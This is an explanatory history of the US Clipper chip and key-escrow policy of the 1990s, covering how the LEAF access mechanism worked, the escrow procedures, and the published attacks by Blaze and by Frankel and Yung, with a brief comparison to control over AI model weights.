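# The Clipper chip and key escrow: allowing wide use of a technology while keeping control of it

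## Encryption, wiretaps and the problem of 1993

The Clipper chip was a microchip for scrambling telephone calls that the US government offered to the public in April 1993. Its cipher was far harder to break by guessing than the one in most commercial products of the time, but the government kept the means to unscramble any call the chip protected, for use when the law allowed a wiretap. Officials hoped to give honest callers privacy without giving criminals a telephone that the police could not tap. Manufacturers and buyers mostly refused the chip, and the government had dropped the policy behind it by the end of the decade. *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by the security researchers Jarvis and Martin, places the episode in the "crypto-wars", half a century of conflict among governments, companies and citizens over the spread of encryption. Since 2020 a similar question has come up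 over powerful AI models, many of which people may use but not copy.

### Keys and guessing

Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone who lacks a secret key, which in modern systems is a number. Diffie and Landau (2007) explain the idea with a pencil-and-paper sum in *Privacy on the Line*, a history of the American politics of wiretapping and encryption. A smaller sum makes the same point. Suppose two friends agree in person on the key 5862, so that they can later arrange a meeting over a tapped telephone line. The meeting is at 09.30, so the caller adds the key to 0930 digit by digit and drops any carried ten. 0 and 5 make 5, 9 and 8 make 17, which leaves 7, and so on until the result is 5792. The caller reads out 5792, and the friend subtracts 5862 in the same way to get 0930. The eavesdropper learns nothing about the time of the meeting, because for every possible time there is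 a key that would have produced 5792.

That level of secrecy requires a key that is random, as long as the message, and never reused. A digitized telephone call runs to thousands of digits a second, so a key as long as the call would be impractical to carry. Encryption devices therefore use a complicated procedure, called a cipher, to mix a short key with the speech so thoroughly that the key can protect the whole call. A key made for one call and then discarded is called a session key.

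The short key has a weakness that the pencil-and-paper method lacked. Only one key will turn the noise into speech, so an eavesdropper can try keys one after another until words come out. Cryptographers assume that the eavesdropper knows how the cipher works. Unless the cipher has a flaw that allows a shortcut, the call's security depends on the number of possible keys.

Engineers measure that number in bits, binary digits that can each be 0 or 1, and every added bit doubles it. The most widely used commercial cipher in 1993 was the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. IBM designed it, and the US government adopted it in 1977 for information that was sensitive but, as Diffie and Landau explain, not covered by the rules for classified material. Banks used it for billion-dollar transfers. According to a declassified history from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications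 and designs the government's ciphers, the agency had pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

By 1993, no one had publicly found a DES key by trial and error. Five years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for $250,000 that found one in 56 hours, after trying a quarter of the possible keys. The Clipper chip's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, which gives about 16 million times as many possible keys. The table shows what that would have meant for the same machine, had it tried every key at the same speed.

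| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9 days |
| 80 bits | 1.2 trillion trillion | about 430,000 years |

### What encryption does to a wiretap

A wiretap intercepts a call between two telephones, usually with the telephone company's help. American police need a court order for one, except in a narrow set of emergencies, and the law requires the company to give them technical assistance. Courts authorised only 1,154 wiretaps in 1994, 76 per cent of them in drug investigations, according to *Big Brother Calling*, a review of an AT&T encryption device.

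A wiretap order gives the police the signal on the wire. If the callers' own devices have encrypted it, the police cannot understand it, and the phone company cannot help because it never had the key. For decades this had troubled the police very little, because secure telephones were expensive and sold mainly to national-security agencies. In the 1980s they cost thousands of dollars each.

By the early 1990s the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) expected that to change. A classified FBI report of 1992, which Jarvis and Martin quote, warned of "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The FBI's director, William Sessions, explained the reasoning to the White House in *Encryption* (Sessions 1993), a briefing the bureau wrote with the NSA and the Justice Department. Few people yet encrypted their voice calls. But telephone networks were going digital, which made encryption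 cheap to add, and customers were moving to cordless and cellular phones, whose radio signals other people could easily pick up, which gave them a reason to want it. One forecast had cordless phones in 68 per cent of American homes by 2000. The officials conceded "a fundamental need" for better security on wireless phones. They also held that investigators had to be able to follow calls as they happened, on both wireless and wired phones, so a fix that took weeks per call would be useless to them.

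The NSA's interest went beyond police work because it intercepts foreign communications. A cheap American device that defeated a wiretap in Chicago would also defeat one in a foreign capital.

In September 1992 a senator told colleagues that the administration would like "trap doors" into all encryption technology that targets of investigations might use (*Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, Congressional Record, 1992). Industry representatives had already opposed the idea in House hearings, arguing that companies needed protection from spies and thieves.

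### The export licence

American law did not prevent people from encrypting whatever they liked at home, but a manufacturer needed a licence from the State Department to export any product that contained encryption. The government classed encryption as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers. The cryptographer Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that even offering free encryption software for download required an arms licence. The department had agreed to approve software quickly if it used either of two ciphers with 40-bit keys, the length in the top row of the table, but DES stayed restricted.

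Export controls also gave the government influence over products sold at home. Diffie and Landau point out that most large American companies made more than half their sales abroad, and that keeping separate domestic and foreign versions of a product was expensive. Jarvis and Martin found that manufacturers often made only the weaker version, so the export rules limited how much protection Americans could buy. Officials could not forbid strong encryption, but they could make it commercially unattractive and offer easy licences to companies that built it the way officials preferred. The rules stayed roughly the same until Washington loosened them in January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000) report in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the industry saw the change as a victory.

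Export controls worked on companies with export sales to lose, but they did a poor job of restraining people who gave software away. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had written a free program for encrypting email called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Someone else put it on the internet with his permission, and it spread around the world. US Customs opened an investigation in 1993. While the case was open, the MIT Press printed the program's code as a 600-page book and sold it through its usual overseas channels. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason. By then, people outside the United States were writing new versions.

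### AT&T's telephone device

A product from AT&T, the telephone company, which also built secure telephones for the government, made the problem urgent. In the autumn of 1991 David Maher, an AT&T engineer, realised that a single signal-processing chip could now do the work of a secure telephone. Diffie and Landau say this cut the cost of building one to between $100 and $200. On 10 September 1992 AT&T announced the Telephone Security Device Model 3600, or TSD-3600, a box slightly larger than a pocket calculator, priced at $1,195 (AT&T, 1992). Diffie and Landau put the initial price at $1,295. The company marketed it to businesses worried about industrial espionage, and cited an estimate that the theft of proprietary information cost American and Canadian firms $20 billion a year.

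The box sat between the handset and the body of an ordinary telephone, and both callers needed one. When a caller pressed a button, the two boxes began converting speech into a stream of 4,800 bits a second and agreed on a session key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each box picks a secret number, computes a second number from it and sends only the second number to the other box. Each then combines the number it received with its own secret, and both arrive at the same key. A listener who hears both transmitted numbers cannot feasibly work out the key. An attacker could still sit in the middle of the line and run a separate encrypted call with each side. To catch this, each box displayed four characters computed from its key, and the callers read them aloud to each other. If the characters matched, no one was in between, and the boxes encrypted the rest of the call with DES.

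Blaze, who then worked at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, judges that the device made eavesdropping, lawful or not, practically impossible with the technology of the day. That alarmed officials more than the strength of DES itself. Banks had used DES for years without troubling the FBI, but now anyone with about $1,200 could buy a device that used it to encrypt telephone calls at home.

AT&T had talked to the NSA before the launch. According to Diffie and Landau, the agency liked the device for government use but worried about its effect on police work. They say it proposed a version whose keys the government could recover and promised to deliver the chips by the autumn of 1992. AT&T agreed to use them in some models. Blaze remembers that the NSA drew up its plans in a hurry after learning of the product. The accounts differ over how ready the NSA was, but the chips did arrive late. Meanwhile,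 AT&T lent prospective customers samples that used DES.

FBI papers from that winter show officials trying to get Clipper into AT&T's next production run, due in early February. Two days before Christmas, an FBI official, Davis (1992), in *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600*, wrote to Sessions urging one last effort to win the outgoing Bush administration's approval to ask AT&T to include the chip. Davis also saw a danger in going ahead, because the new officials might disown an "exploitable" chip if news of it came out before the Clinton administration had settled in. Clinton took office on 20 January 1993. Six days later FBI officials briefed George Tenet, who handled intelligence matters on the National Security Council staff.

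On 9 February they followed up with a plan, set out in *Clipper Encryption* (Sessions, 1993), that relied on the government's purchasing power. AT&T would have made 10,000 devices with DES by 1 April. The government would buy 9,000 Clipper devices at about $1,000 each, and the leading candidate to pay the $9 million was a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. Police and drug investigators would get secure telephones at half the price of the ones they were using.

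On 16 April 1993 the White House announced the Clipper initiative, and a Clipper-equipped TSD-3600E came out at the same time. AT&T recalled the DES model, the TSD-3600D, which Blaze says quickly disappeared from the market. Congress had not outlawed the DES model, but a large order and the prospect of easy exports were enough to persuade AT&T, which already did much of its business with the government, to withdraw it.

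### Key escrow

In law, escrow means that a third party holds something valuable until agreed conditions are met. In key escrow, a third party called an escrow agent holds all or part of an encryption key, or the means to recover it, for release under set conditions. Clipper would have two escrow agents, both outside law enforcement, and each would hold half of the secret key built into each chip. Every call would carry an encrypted copy of its session key, and decrypting that copy would take both halves, so neither agent could listen to a call alone. Both agents would need to see legal authority before releasing their halves.

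Sessions promised the White House that users could be completely confident that even the government could not decrypt their calls without legal process. The February 9 briefing added that the procedures had to be flawless and create "a strong perception" of being so. Ten days later, the briefing Sessions sent on behalf of the three agencies went further than the White House ever did in public. It concluded that technical solutions of this sort would work only if every encryption product contained them, and that this would take legislation. The announcement, as quoted by USACM (1994), a computing society's policy committee, called the initiative "a voluntary program". The officials behind Clipper thus doubted from the start that a voluntary chip would be enough on its own.

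### The same problem with AI models

Encryption is a general-purpose tool. Most people use it harmlessly, a few use it to hide crimes, and nobody can recall copies once they are out, as the customs investigators found with PGP. Powerful AI models have the same features. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. A developer that lets anyone download the weights has released an open-weight model and cannot take it back. A developer can instead offer access only through an application programming interface (API). With API-only access, users send their questions to the developer's servers and get answers, but the weights never leave, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Key escrow differs in that it gave users the tool itself and kept back only a key.

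Both arrangements let the public use something while someone else keeps some control over it. Four questions are central to any such arrangement.

1. Who holds the control, and who can order its use? These may be different bodies, as with an escrow agent and a court.
2. What does the law-abiding user give up? Most users will never be a target, and they bear the cost all the same.
3. Does the limit hold against people who want to evade it?
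4. What can people use instead? A buyer who disliked Clipper in 1993 could look for a foreign product or download PGP for nothing.

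## How the Clipper chip gave the government access

The government published the design in two stages. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), released on 16 April 1993, contained the president's directive and an outline of how the police would read a suspect's call. In February 1994 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards for federal computer systems, issued the formal version as FIPS 185, the *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). It applied to unclassified speech, faxes and computer data sent over telephone lines. The cipher and the exact method for building the block of data that gave the police access stayed classified.

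The fullest public account is therefore *Key Escrowing Today*, a paper by two insiders that describes the system as it stood in June 1994. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system at the government's invitation, and Miles Smid managed the escrow system at NIST. The paper lists the safeguards in detail but does not assess how well they would work.

### Three keys

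Mykotronx, a company in California, designed the chip, and VLSI Technology manufactured it. Mykotronx's programming equipment then wrote a 32-bit serial number and two 80-bit keys into each chip. The owner never saw the serial number or the keys. The unit key was unique to each chip, and the government kept a copy of it in two halves. Chips that could communicate with each other all had the same family key. The telephones supplied a third key, the session key, which changed with every call.

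| Key | Who had it | How long it lasted | What it unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session key | The two phones on a call | One call | The conversation |
| Unit key | One chip, and the government in two halves | The life of the chip | The session key of every call made with that chip |
| Family key | Every chip, and the police decryption machine | The life of the chip | The outer layer of the access data, including the serial number |

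The chip's makers built it to resist anyone who opened it to read or change its contents. NIST estimated in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to defeat this protection. A laboratory that succeeded would have learned the cipher and the family key, which all the chips shared, but the unit key of only that one chip.

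### One call

Suppose two people own the Clipper version of AT&T's telephone device. One of them presses the button, and the devices agree on an 80-bit session key through the Diffie-Hellman exchange described earlier. Each device passes the key to its chip. Before any speech goes out, each chip builds the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF:

1. It encrypts the session key with its own unit key, which produces 80 bits.
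2. It adds its 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed partly from the session key. The total is now 128 bits.
3. It encrypts all 128 bits with the family key.

Each device sends its LEAF to the other, along with a 64-bit starting value for the cipher. The receiving chip already has the session key, so it does not need the LEAF to decrypt the call, but it will not do so until it receives a valid one. Without that rule, a manufacturer could have built a phone that used the government's cipher but left out the LEAF.

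The receiving chip also had the family key, so it could remove the outer layer and test whether the checksum fit the call. It could not test the encrypted session key, because it did not have the other chip's unit key. Enforcement therefore depended entirely on the 16-bit checksum, which Blaze showed in 1994 was too short.

Once both chips have accepted a LEAF, they use the session key and a cipher called Skipjack to encrypt and decrypt the digitized speech. The callers hear each other normally, and anyone else on the line hears noise.

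### Reading the call

As with any wiretap, the police first get a court order and take it to the telephone company, which normally sends the suspect's calls over a leased line to a monitoring site. If the investigators there suspect encryption, they run the line through a Key Escrow Decrypt Processor. This is a PC with a special circuit board, and it needs a physical key to start.

This machine uses the family key to remove the outer layer of encryption from each LEAF, then displays the serial numbers of the two chips. The investigators can now tell which chips are in use, but they cannot hear the callers because the session key is still encrypted under a unit key. This step does not require the escrow agents, so anyone with the family key could identify the chips on any Clipper call they intercepted.

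The investigators then send the serial number of the suspect's chip to both escrow agents, with a certificate that the wiretap is lawful. Two staff members from each agent carry floppy disks to the monitoring site, check that the machine is the one named in the request, and load the two halves of the unit key. The machine combines the halves, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key in the LEAF, and uses the session key to decrypt the speech. It can also decrypt calls the investigators recorded while waiting. They can follow new calls almost as they happen, because the machine can decrypt the session key in every new LEAF from that chip without another request.

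Carrying the key halves by hand on disks was a temporary measure. Denning and Smid reported that the planned automated system would send them electronically, with the aim of decrypting calls within two hours of a valid request. In theory, that answered the FBI's objection to any method that took weeks per call.

One unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of a conversation, because both chips used the same session key. NIST wrote this requirement into the standard after someone pointed out that two different keys could leave the police able to decrypt only one side of a call, or force them to get orders against both parties. The police could therefore decrypt what a person said to a suspect without requesting the key to that person's own chip. An ordinary wiretap also picks up whoever is on the other end.

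A more serious drawback was that the unit key never changed, so anyone who obtained it could decrypt all of the chip's future calls and any past calls they had recorded. A company raised this with NIST and said that a technical fix was possible. The agency replied that escrow procedures should control the use of the unit key, and that later chips could include technical controls. The first chips relied on officials to stop using the key when a 30-day wiretap order expired.

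### Why one half was useless

The "halves" were not pieces of the key. Each was 80 bits long, the same length as the key itself, and the key emerged only when a machine combined them with an operation called exclusive-or, or XOR. XOR compares two binary numbers place by place and gives 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. With eight-bit numbers instead of 80-bit ones, a split could look like this:

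| Holder | Number |
|---|---|
| Escrow agent A | 10110010 |
| Escrow agent B | 01101100 |
| The chip (unit key) | 11011110 |

Suppose a dishonest employee of agent A copies 10110010. If agent B's number were also 10110010, the unit key would be 00000000. If agent B's number were 01001101, the unit key would be 11111111. Each of the 256 possible keys matches exactly one number that agent B could hold, and agent B's number is random, so all 256 keys remain equally likely and the employee has learned nothing about the key. The meeting time in the pencil-and-paper sum was protected for the same reason.

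Giving each escrow agency half of the 80-bit key would have been far less secure. An employee with the first 40 bits would have had only the other 40 to guess, and a machine as fast as the one that broke DES in 1998 could have tried every possibility in about 12 seconds.

Splitting the keys protected them in storage but not while they were being generated. Under FIPS 185, the two components were to be "independently generated and stored by an escrow agent". In practice, as Denning and Smid describe it, both agents fed random numbers into a single workstation, which generated the unit key and one component and computed the other by XOR, so the whole key briefly existed on one computer. NIST acknowledged that the chip had no built-in two-party control and that it was relying on administrative rules instead.

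The workstation was in the kind of room the government uses for its most sensitive intelligence. Staff from both agents had to be present, and if one person needed to leave, everyone left and locked the door with two locks. The equipment could program about 120 chips an hour. The workstation encrypted each component with another key that both agents had to help reconstruct, and wrote four copies to floppy disks. The agents took the disks away in tamper-detecting packages and kept them in safes that needed two people to open. At the end of the session, the staff erased the keys from the workstation and locked up its hard disks.

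### Who could order a release

On 4 February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST and the Treasury Department's Automated Systems Division as the two escrow agents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) said that both could protect sensitive information and respond quickly when a wiretap required keys. Both agents belonged to the executive branch, as did the federal investigators who would request keys from them.

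The U.S. Department of Justice published the rules for requesting key components the same day, in *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994). A request had to name the agency and the person responsible, certify that the wiretap was lawful, and give the wiretap's end date and a docket number or similar reference for the legal authority. It also had to give the serial numbers of the suspect's chip and of the decryption machine. The department wrote separate rules for three kinds of wiretap.

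| Wiretap | Who certified it | Role of a government lawyer | Required report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal criminal investigation | The investigating agency or the Attorney General | Confirmed the agency's certificate "as soon thereafter as practicable" | To the office that administers the federal courts |
| State or local investigation | The chief prosecutor of the state or locality | The prosecutor made the request personally | None; the prosecutor could choose to mention the key in the usual wiretap report |
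| Foreign intelligence | An agency taking part in the wiretap, or the Attorney General | The Justice Department's intelligence office confirmed the agency's certificate | To the intelligence committees of Congress |

Under the outline of April 1993, investigators would take the court order itself to the escrow agents. The final rules of 1994 were looser, and the agents received only a certificate that identified the order. For a federal wiretap, they had to release the key components when the certificate arrived, and the lawyer's confirmation could follow later. The rules gave the agents no power to question whether the wiretap was justified. A judge still had to approve an ordinary criminal wiretap but played no part in releasing the key. The escrow agents created a record of every request and protected users against a rogue investigator who had no certificate, but they offered much less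 protection against an agency willing to certify something false.

When a wiretap ended, the investigators had to erase the unit key from the decryption machine and send confirmation to both escrow agents. If no confirmation arrived, the agents were to tell the Justice Department, which would investigate. The department promised to check every federal case, but said only that it "may" check state ones. Its rules ended by stating that they created no rights for people whose calls the police intercepted, and that a breach of the rules was no ground for keeping otherwise lawful wiretap evidence out of court.

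Nobody had tested these arrangements in a real case when Denning and Smid wrote. Mykotronx's facility had begun programming chips in September 1993, but until May 1994 the police had no machine that could decrypt calls encrypted by the chips. By June 1994 the escrow agents had not released any operational keys.

### Skipjack and its reviewers

The NSA began designing Skipjack in 1987, basing it on a family of ciphers it had developed for classified information. Skipjack encrypts 64 bits at a time in 32 rounds, using an 80-bit key. The NSA kept the design secret, so buyers could not have outside cryptographers examine it, though they could with DES. To reassure them, the government invited experts to study the cipher and publish their conclusions. Five accepted, including Denning and David Maher, the AT&T engineer behind the telephone device.

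*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) presented three conclusions, the first about guessing keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 36 years for a search of Skipjack's keys to become as cheap as a search of DES keys was in 1993, because Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer and each extra bit requires one more halving. At the same rate, a machine priced like the one that broke DES in 1998 could break Skipjack in about 2034.

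The reviewers also found no significant risk that a shortcut could break the cipher without trying all the keys. They relied heavily on the NSA's own evaluation, in which dozens of people had tried to break the cipher, many of them for a year or more. The reviewers met twice, a month apart, for three days each time, and said they had no time for an evaluation on that scale. They mostly examined how the NSA had done its work, then added tests of their own, some of them on a Cray supercomputer at the NSA. They checked whether Skipjack's output looked random and whether the cipher was vulnerable to differential cryptanalysis, a method that compares how a cipher encrypts pairs of slightly different messages.

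Later evidence supports them. The NSA published Skipjack in June 1998, and outside cryptographers began studying it at once. After a week, *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) reported as its main result an attack on an altered version of the cipher, not on Skipjack itself.

The third conclusion was that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy. The government kept the cipher secret for other reasons. Anyone who knew it could have built a product that used it without a working LEAF and still worked with genuine Clipper phones. Publication would also have exposed techniques that the NSA used to protect classified information. NIST accepted the first reason explicitly, calling a classified cipher "essential" to key escrow. Because the cipher was secret, makers had to buy a tamper-resistant chip and could not add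 Skipjack to a product as software, which users can read and alter.

The reviewers who examined Skipjack noted that a caller's security also depended on the escrow agents, the programming of the chips and the conduct of the police, and they left those subjects for a later report.

### Cost and legal status

NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. Courts authorised 1,154 wiretaps in 1994. If all of them had involved a Clipper phone, the running cost would have been about $14,000 per wiretap, but in practice almost none would have involved one. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the chip's initial price as $16 unprogrammed and $26 programmed. The government also had to license a patent on the key-splitting method from Silvio Micali, a professor at MIT, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *1994* (2005), a course reading list on the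 dispute.

Nobody had to use the chip. The president told the Attorney General to buy Clipper devices with money from the Justice Department's forfeiture fund and to ask manufacturers to install the chip. Federal agencies could choose it in place of DES, and NIST wrote that businesses and private citizens were free to ignore the standard "if they see fit". The State Department allowed exports to most foreign buyers after an initial review, which gave Clipper products an advantage over DES products.

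The government planned to extend key escrow beyond the telephone. Capstone was a more advanced chip that added digital signatures and key exchange to Clipper's functions. Tessera, a plug-in computer card containing Capstone, was at first meant for secure military email. The NSA renamed it Fortezza because a company owned the name Tessera.

In April 1993 officials declined to rule out legal limits on other kinds of encryption, calling it a question for a policy review. By the time NIST approved the standard, the administration had announced that it would not propose any such limits. That commitment applied only to new legislation, and export controls on other strong encryption products remained.

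### The case for the chip

The government began its case for Clipper by arguing that honest users would get a cipher stronger than DES. In *Questions and Answers About the Clinton Administration's Encryption Policy* (1994), officials said that key escrow products would be more secure, more convenient and less expensive than others readily available. The price claim is hard to believe, since AT&T's Clipper device sold for more than $1,000, roughly the price announced for its DES model.

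Officials also stressed that the police needed the same legal authority to listen to a Clipper call as to any other. A Clipper phone kept out business rivals and amateur eavesdroppers, which an ordinary telephone did not, and left its owner no more exposed to a lawful wiretap. But a buyer who chose it over AT&T's DES model gave up protection against the government and had to trust the escrow system. Whether the ordinary telephone or the DES model seemed the right comparison depended on what a buyer expected to be able to buy. Under the directive, the public would know that the government could gain access to the keys.

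The administration presented Clipper as a way to avoid harsher measures. In April 1993 the White House described it as a middle course between banning encryption and recognizing a right to unbreakable encryption. Later that year, in an answer that the EFF republished, officials reasoned that if key escrow became the easiest protection to get, the government would not need the "far more drastic step" of regulating private encryption. In *Statement of the Vice President* (1994), Al Gore called encryption "a law and order issue" and said that codebreaking had turned the tide in the Pacific during the Second World War. A week later he was more flexible about the method but not about the aim, according to a news report that Ellison quoted in *My letter to Gore* (1994). Gore said the government would go ahead unless someone found a better answer, and that "the burden is on those who say there is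 a better solution".

Denning argued in a newspaper article that February that letting everyone use scramblers the government could not decode would put all communication on the new networks out of reach of lawful interception. Denning called this "folly" in a world of organised crime and terrorism. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer, wrote in *Wired* that the chip's critics wanted to make wiretapping impossible because they would not trust courts, escrow agents or anyone else, and put this down to "romantic high-tech anarchism".

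Neither argument explained why a criminal would buy a phone that the government had said it could tap. Twenty-one people and organisations raised this in their comments on the standard, and NIST answered that the administration was encouraging wide use of key escrow to make strong encryption available and affordable. The implied reasoning was that criminals, like everyone else, would use whatever phones were common, and would need a Clipper phone to have an encrypted call with someone who owned one. Denning and Smid conceded that people determined to avoid government access could use another form of encryption among themselves. The chip could therefore help the police only against suspects who did not do this, and only if enough ordinary customers bought it first.

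## The weakness Matt Blaze found in 1994

A Clipper chip would not decrypt anything until it received a valid LEAF, the block of data from which the police could recover the session key. In early 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that a computer could usually get round this rule within an hour or so by guessing.

### A card on loan from the NSA

Blaze had just started his career at AT&T, which sold the Clipper telephone. He recalls getting a pair of the company's telephone devices but learning little from them. Then a group from the NSA visited the laboratory to answer questions about the chip. At the end of the meeting, Blaze and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, asked half-jokingly whether they could post a summary online, and the visitors agreed. A week after the two posted a plain factual account, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland.

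Blaze came home with samples of Tessera, a plug-in card for secure email whose Capstone chip did everything a Clipper chip did. The agency asked only that he experiment with them and perhaps find interesting uses. He asked if he could publish his results, and the agency agreed.

The card made experiments easy. To test a Clipper chip directly, Blaze would have had to remove it from a telephone, work out what each of its pins did and build a connection to his computer. The card slotted into a reader, and his own programs could send data to the card's chip and read its replies.

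Blaze asked what prevented someone from using Skipjack without sending the data that let the government recover the key, a question the hardware could help answer. Most critics at the time were asking instead whether to trust the government with the keys, or how the secret cipher worked.

### What the tests showed

Blaze knew the LEAF's published outline but not the family key or the checksum formula, so he gave the card altered LEAFs to see which ones it would accept. The card rejected a LEAF from an earlier session key, so a user could not save one and reuse it. It also rejected a LEAF that came with the wrong starting value for the cipher, and any LEAF in which he had flipped a single one of its 128 bits.

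These refusals also showed Blaze what the card was checking. A receiving chip cannot read the session key inside the LEAF, so it must compute the 16-bit checksum from the session key and starting value it already has, then compare the result with the checksum in the LEAF.

Blaze then tried to guess a LEAF that his own card would accept. His computer generated 128 random bits and sent them to the card. The card removed the outer layer of encryption with the family key, which left 128 random bits, and compared 16 of them with the checksum it expected. Those 16 bits match by chance once in 65,536 tries on average. When they matched, the card accepted the whole LEAF, although the other 112 bits were still random.

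A cheating sender could attach that block to a message in place of the real LEAF. The recipient's unmodified device would make the same comparison and decrypt the message normally. A wiretapper who removed the outer layer would find a random serial number, almost certainly one that belonged to no chip, and 80 random bits in place of the encrypted session key, so the escrow agents would have nothing useful to release.

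### How long the guessing took

Each try is independent, so the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (65,535/65,536)^*n*. The chance reaches one half at about 45,000 tries. The average number of tries needed is 65,536, by which point the chance is 63 per cent. Blaze's paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, gives the average time as about 42 minutes, a figure that Denning and Smid repeated. At that rate, each try takes 38 milliseconds and the chance of success reaches one half after 29 minutes.

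The draft that first reached the press gave 28 minutes for the attack. Bellovin's posted summary, *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (1994), shows that this figure came from multiplying 32,768 tries by 50 milliseconds. But 32,768 is the average for searching a list of 65,536 entries of which exactly one works. Random blocks aren't guaranteed to include one that works within 65,536 tries, so the average is twice as high. In September, Blaze announced a final version of the paper, dated 20 August, with a few minor errors corrected (*Final version of Clipper Protocol Failure paper*, 1994).

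Each bit added to the checksum would have doubled the work of the attack. Bellovin also pointed out that a cheat could run several cards at once. The table shows how both would change Blaze's time of 42 minutes.

| Checksum length | Average number of tries | Time with one card | Time with 100 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (actual) | 65,536 | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 24 bits | 17 million | 7.5 days | 1.8 hours |
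| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5.2 years | 19 days |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The designers had little room for a longer checksum. According to a NIST technical fact sheet (1994), manufacturers at first opposed any checksum, because an error on the line could then stop a call from working. They accepted one on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The encrypted session key took 80 bits and the serial number took 32, which left 16 for the checksum. The serial number was originally 25 bits, but grew so that several manufacturers could make chips without running out of numbers. If it had stayed at 25 bits, the checksum could have had 23, and Blaze's search would have taken nearly four days.

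### The replies

Blaze circulated the draft to a few colleagues in April and sent a copy to his contacts at the NSA, who he says were "extremely good natured about it". In May someone passed it to the *New York Times*. On 2 June Markoff (1994) wrote on the newspaper's front page, in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, that the technology "simply does not work as advertised". Some AT&T executives could not see why their own laboratory would publish the finding, but the laboratory's managers defended Blaze.

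Officials did not dispute the finding. NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, issued the same day, noted that the attack did not help anyone eavesdrop, as Blaze himself had said. It also quoted his view that the search was too slow for a telephone call. Denning and Smid added that AT&T's telephone device had no connection through which a user could test LEAFs, and that it timed out if it did not receive a valid one quickly.

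The cryptographers Frankel and Yung noted another limit in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* (1995). On a telephone call, both sides send a LEAF and use the same session key, so one person's forgery achieves nothing if the other person's LEAF is genuine. The attack was therefore mainly a threat to the escrow of email. An email carries only the sender's LEAF, and the sender can leave a computer searching overnight for a forgery before sending the message.

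AT&T went too far in its own defence when a spokesman told the online newsletter CyberWire Dispatch (1994) that the findings "had nothing to do with the Government standard". The standard covered computer data as well as speech, and its LEAF had the same 16-bit checksum. AT&T's own design protected the telephone. The spokesman also acknowledged that Clipper itself had not gone through this kind of testing. An NSA source told the newsletter that the paper was "a major embarrassment for the program" and promised a fix, but would not comment on whether Clipper would get a similar review.

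NIST maintained in a fact sheet that the designers had "fully understood" such attacks from the start and had judged 16 bits adequate for telephones. Even if so, the NSA had put the same checksum on a prototype card for email, where it was not adequate. The remedy was to have production cards count faulty LEAFs and pause or lock up after too many. Frankel and Yung objected that anyone could then disable a stranger's device by sending it a stream of bad LEAFs, which would make it unsuitable for users who could not tolerate an interruption. Blaze told Markoff that a few simple changes would fix the flaw, but that the government might have to start the design over to make them.

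NIST and the NSA also argued that anyone who wanted to evade a wiretap would choose something easier, such as a device without escrow or a second layer of encryption. Martin Hellman, the Stanford cryptographer who helped invent the key exchange that AT&T's device used, thought the government was betting that most criminals would not go to the trouble. He mentioned Oliver North, the White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, who was careful about security but forgot that backup tapes held copies of his email. Denning said the flaw did not undermine Clipper. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former chief lawyer, later wrote that bypassing escrow took "considerable effort" (quoted in Matthew Green's *A history of backdoors*, 2015). For email, however, it took only 42 minutes of unattended computer time.

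### Using another chip's LEAF

Frankel and Yung found a way around the rule that required no guessing. They gave the same session key to two chips, A and B, of the model used in AT&T's telephone. Chip A encrypted a message and produced a starting value and a LEAF. Frankel and Yung wanted chip B to send its own message with chip A's LEAF attached.

Chip B let the user enter a starting value only when decrypting. When encrypting, it generated its own, which would not have matched chip A's LEAF. Frankel and Yung therefore put chip B into decryption mode and entered chip A's starting value and LEAF. In this mode the chip turns the session key and starting value into a stream of bits and combines it with the message by XOR, the operation that joined the two halves of a unit key. XOR with zero leaves a number unchanged, so when they fed the chip only zeros, it output the stream itself. They combined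 this stream with a message of their own and attached chip A's LEAF, and chip B accepted and decrypted the result.

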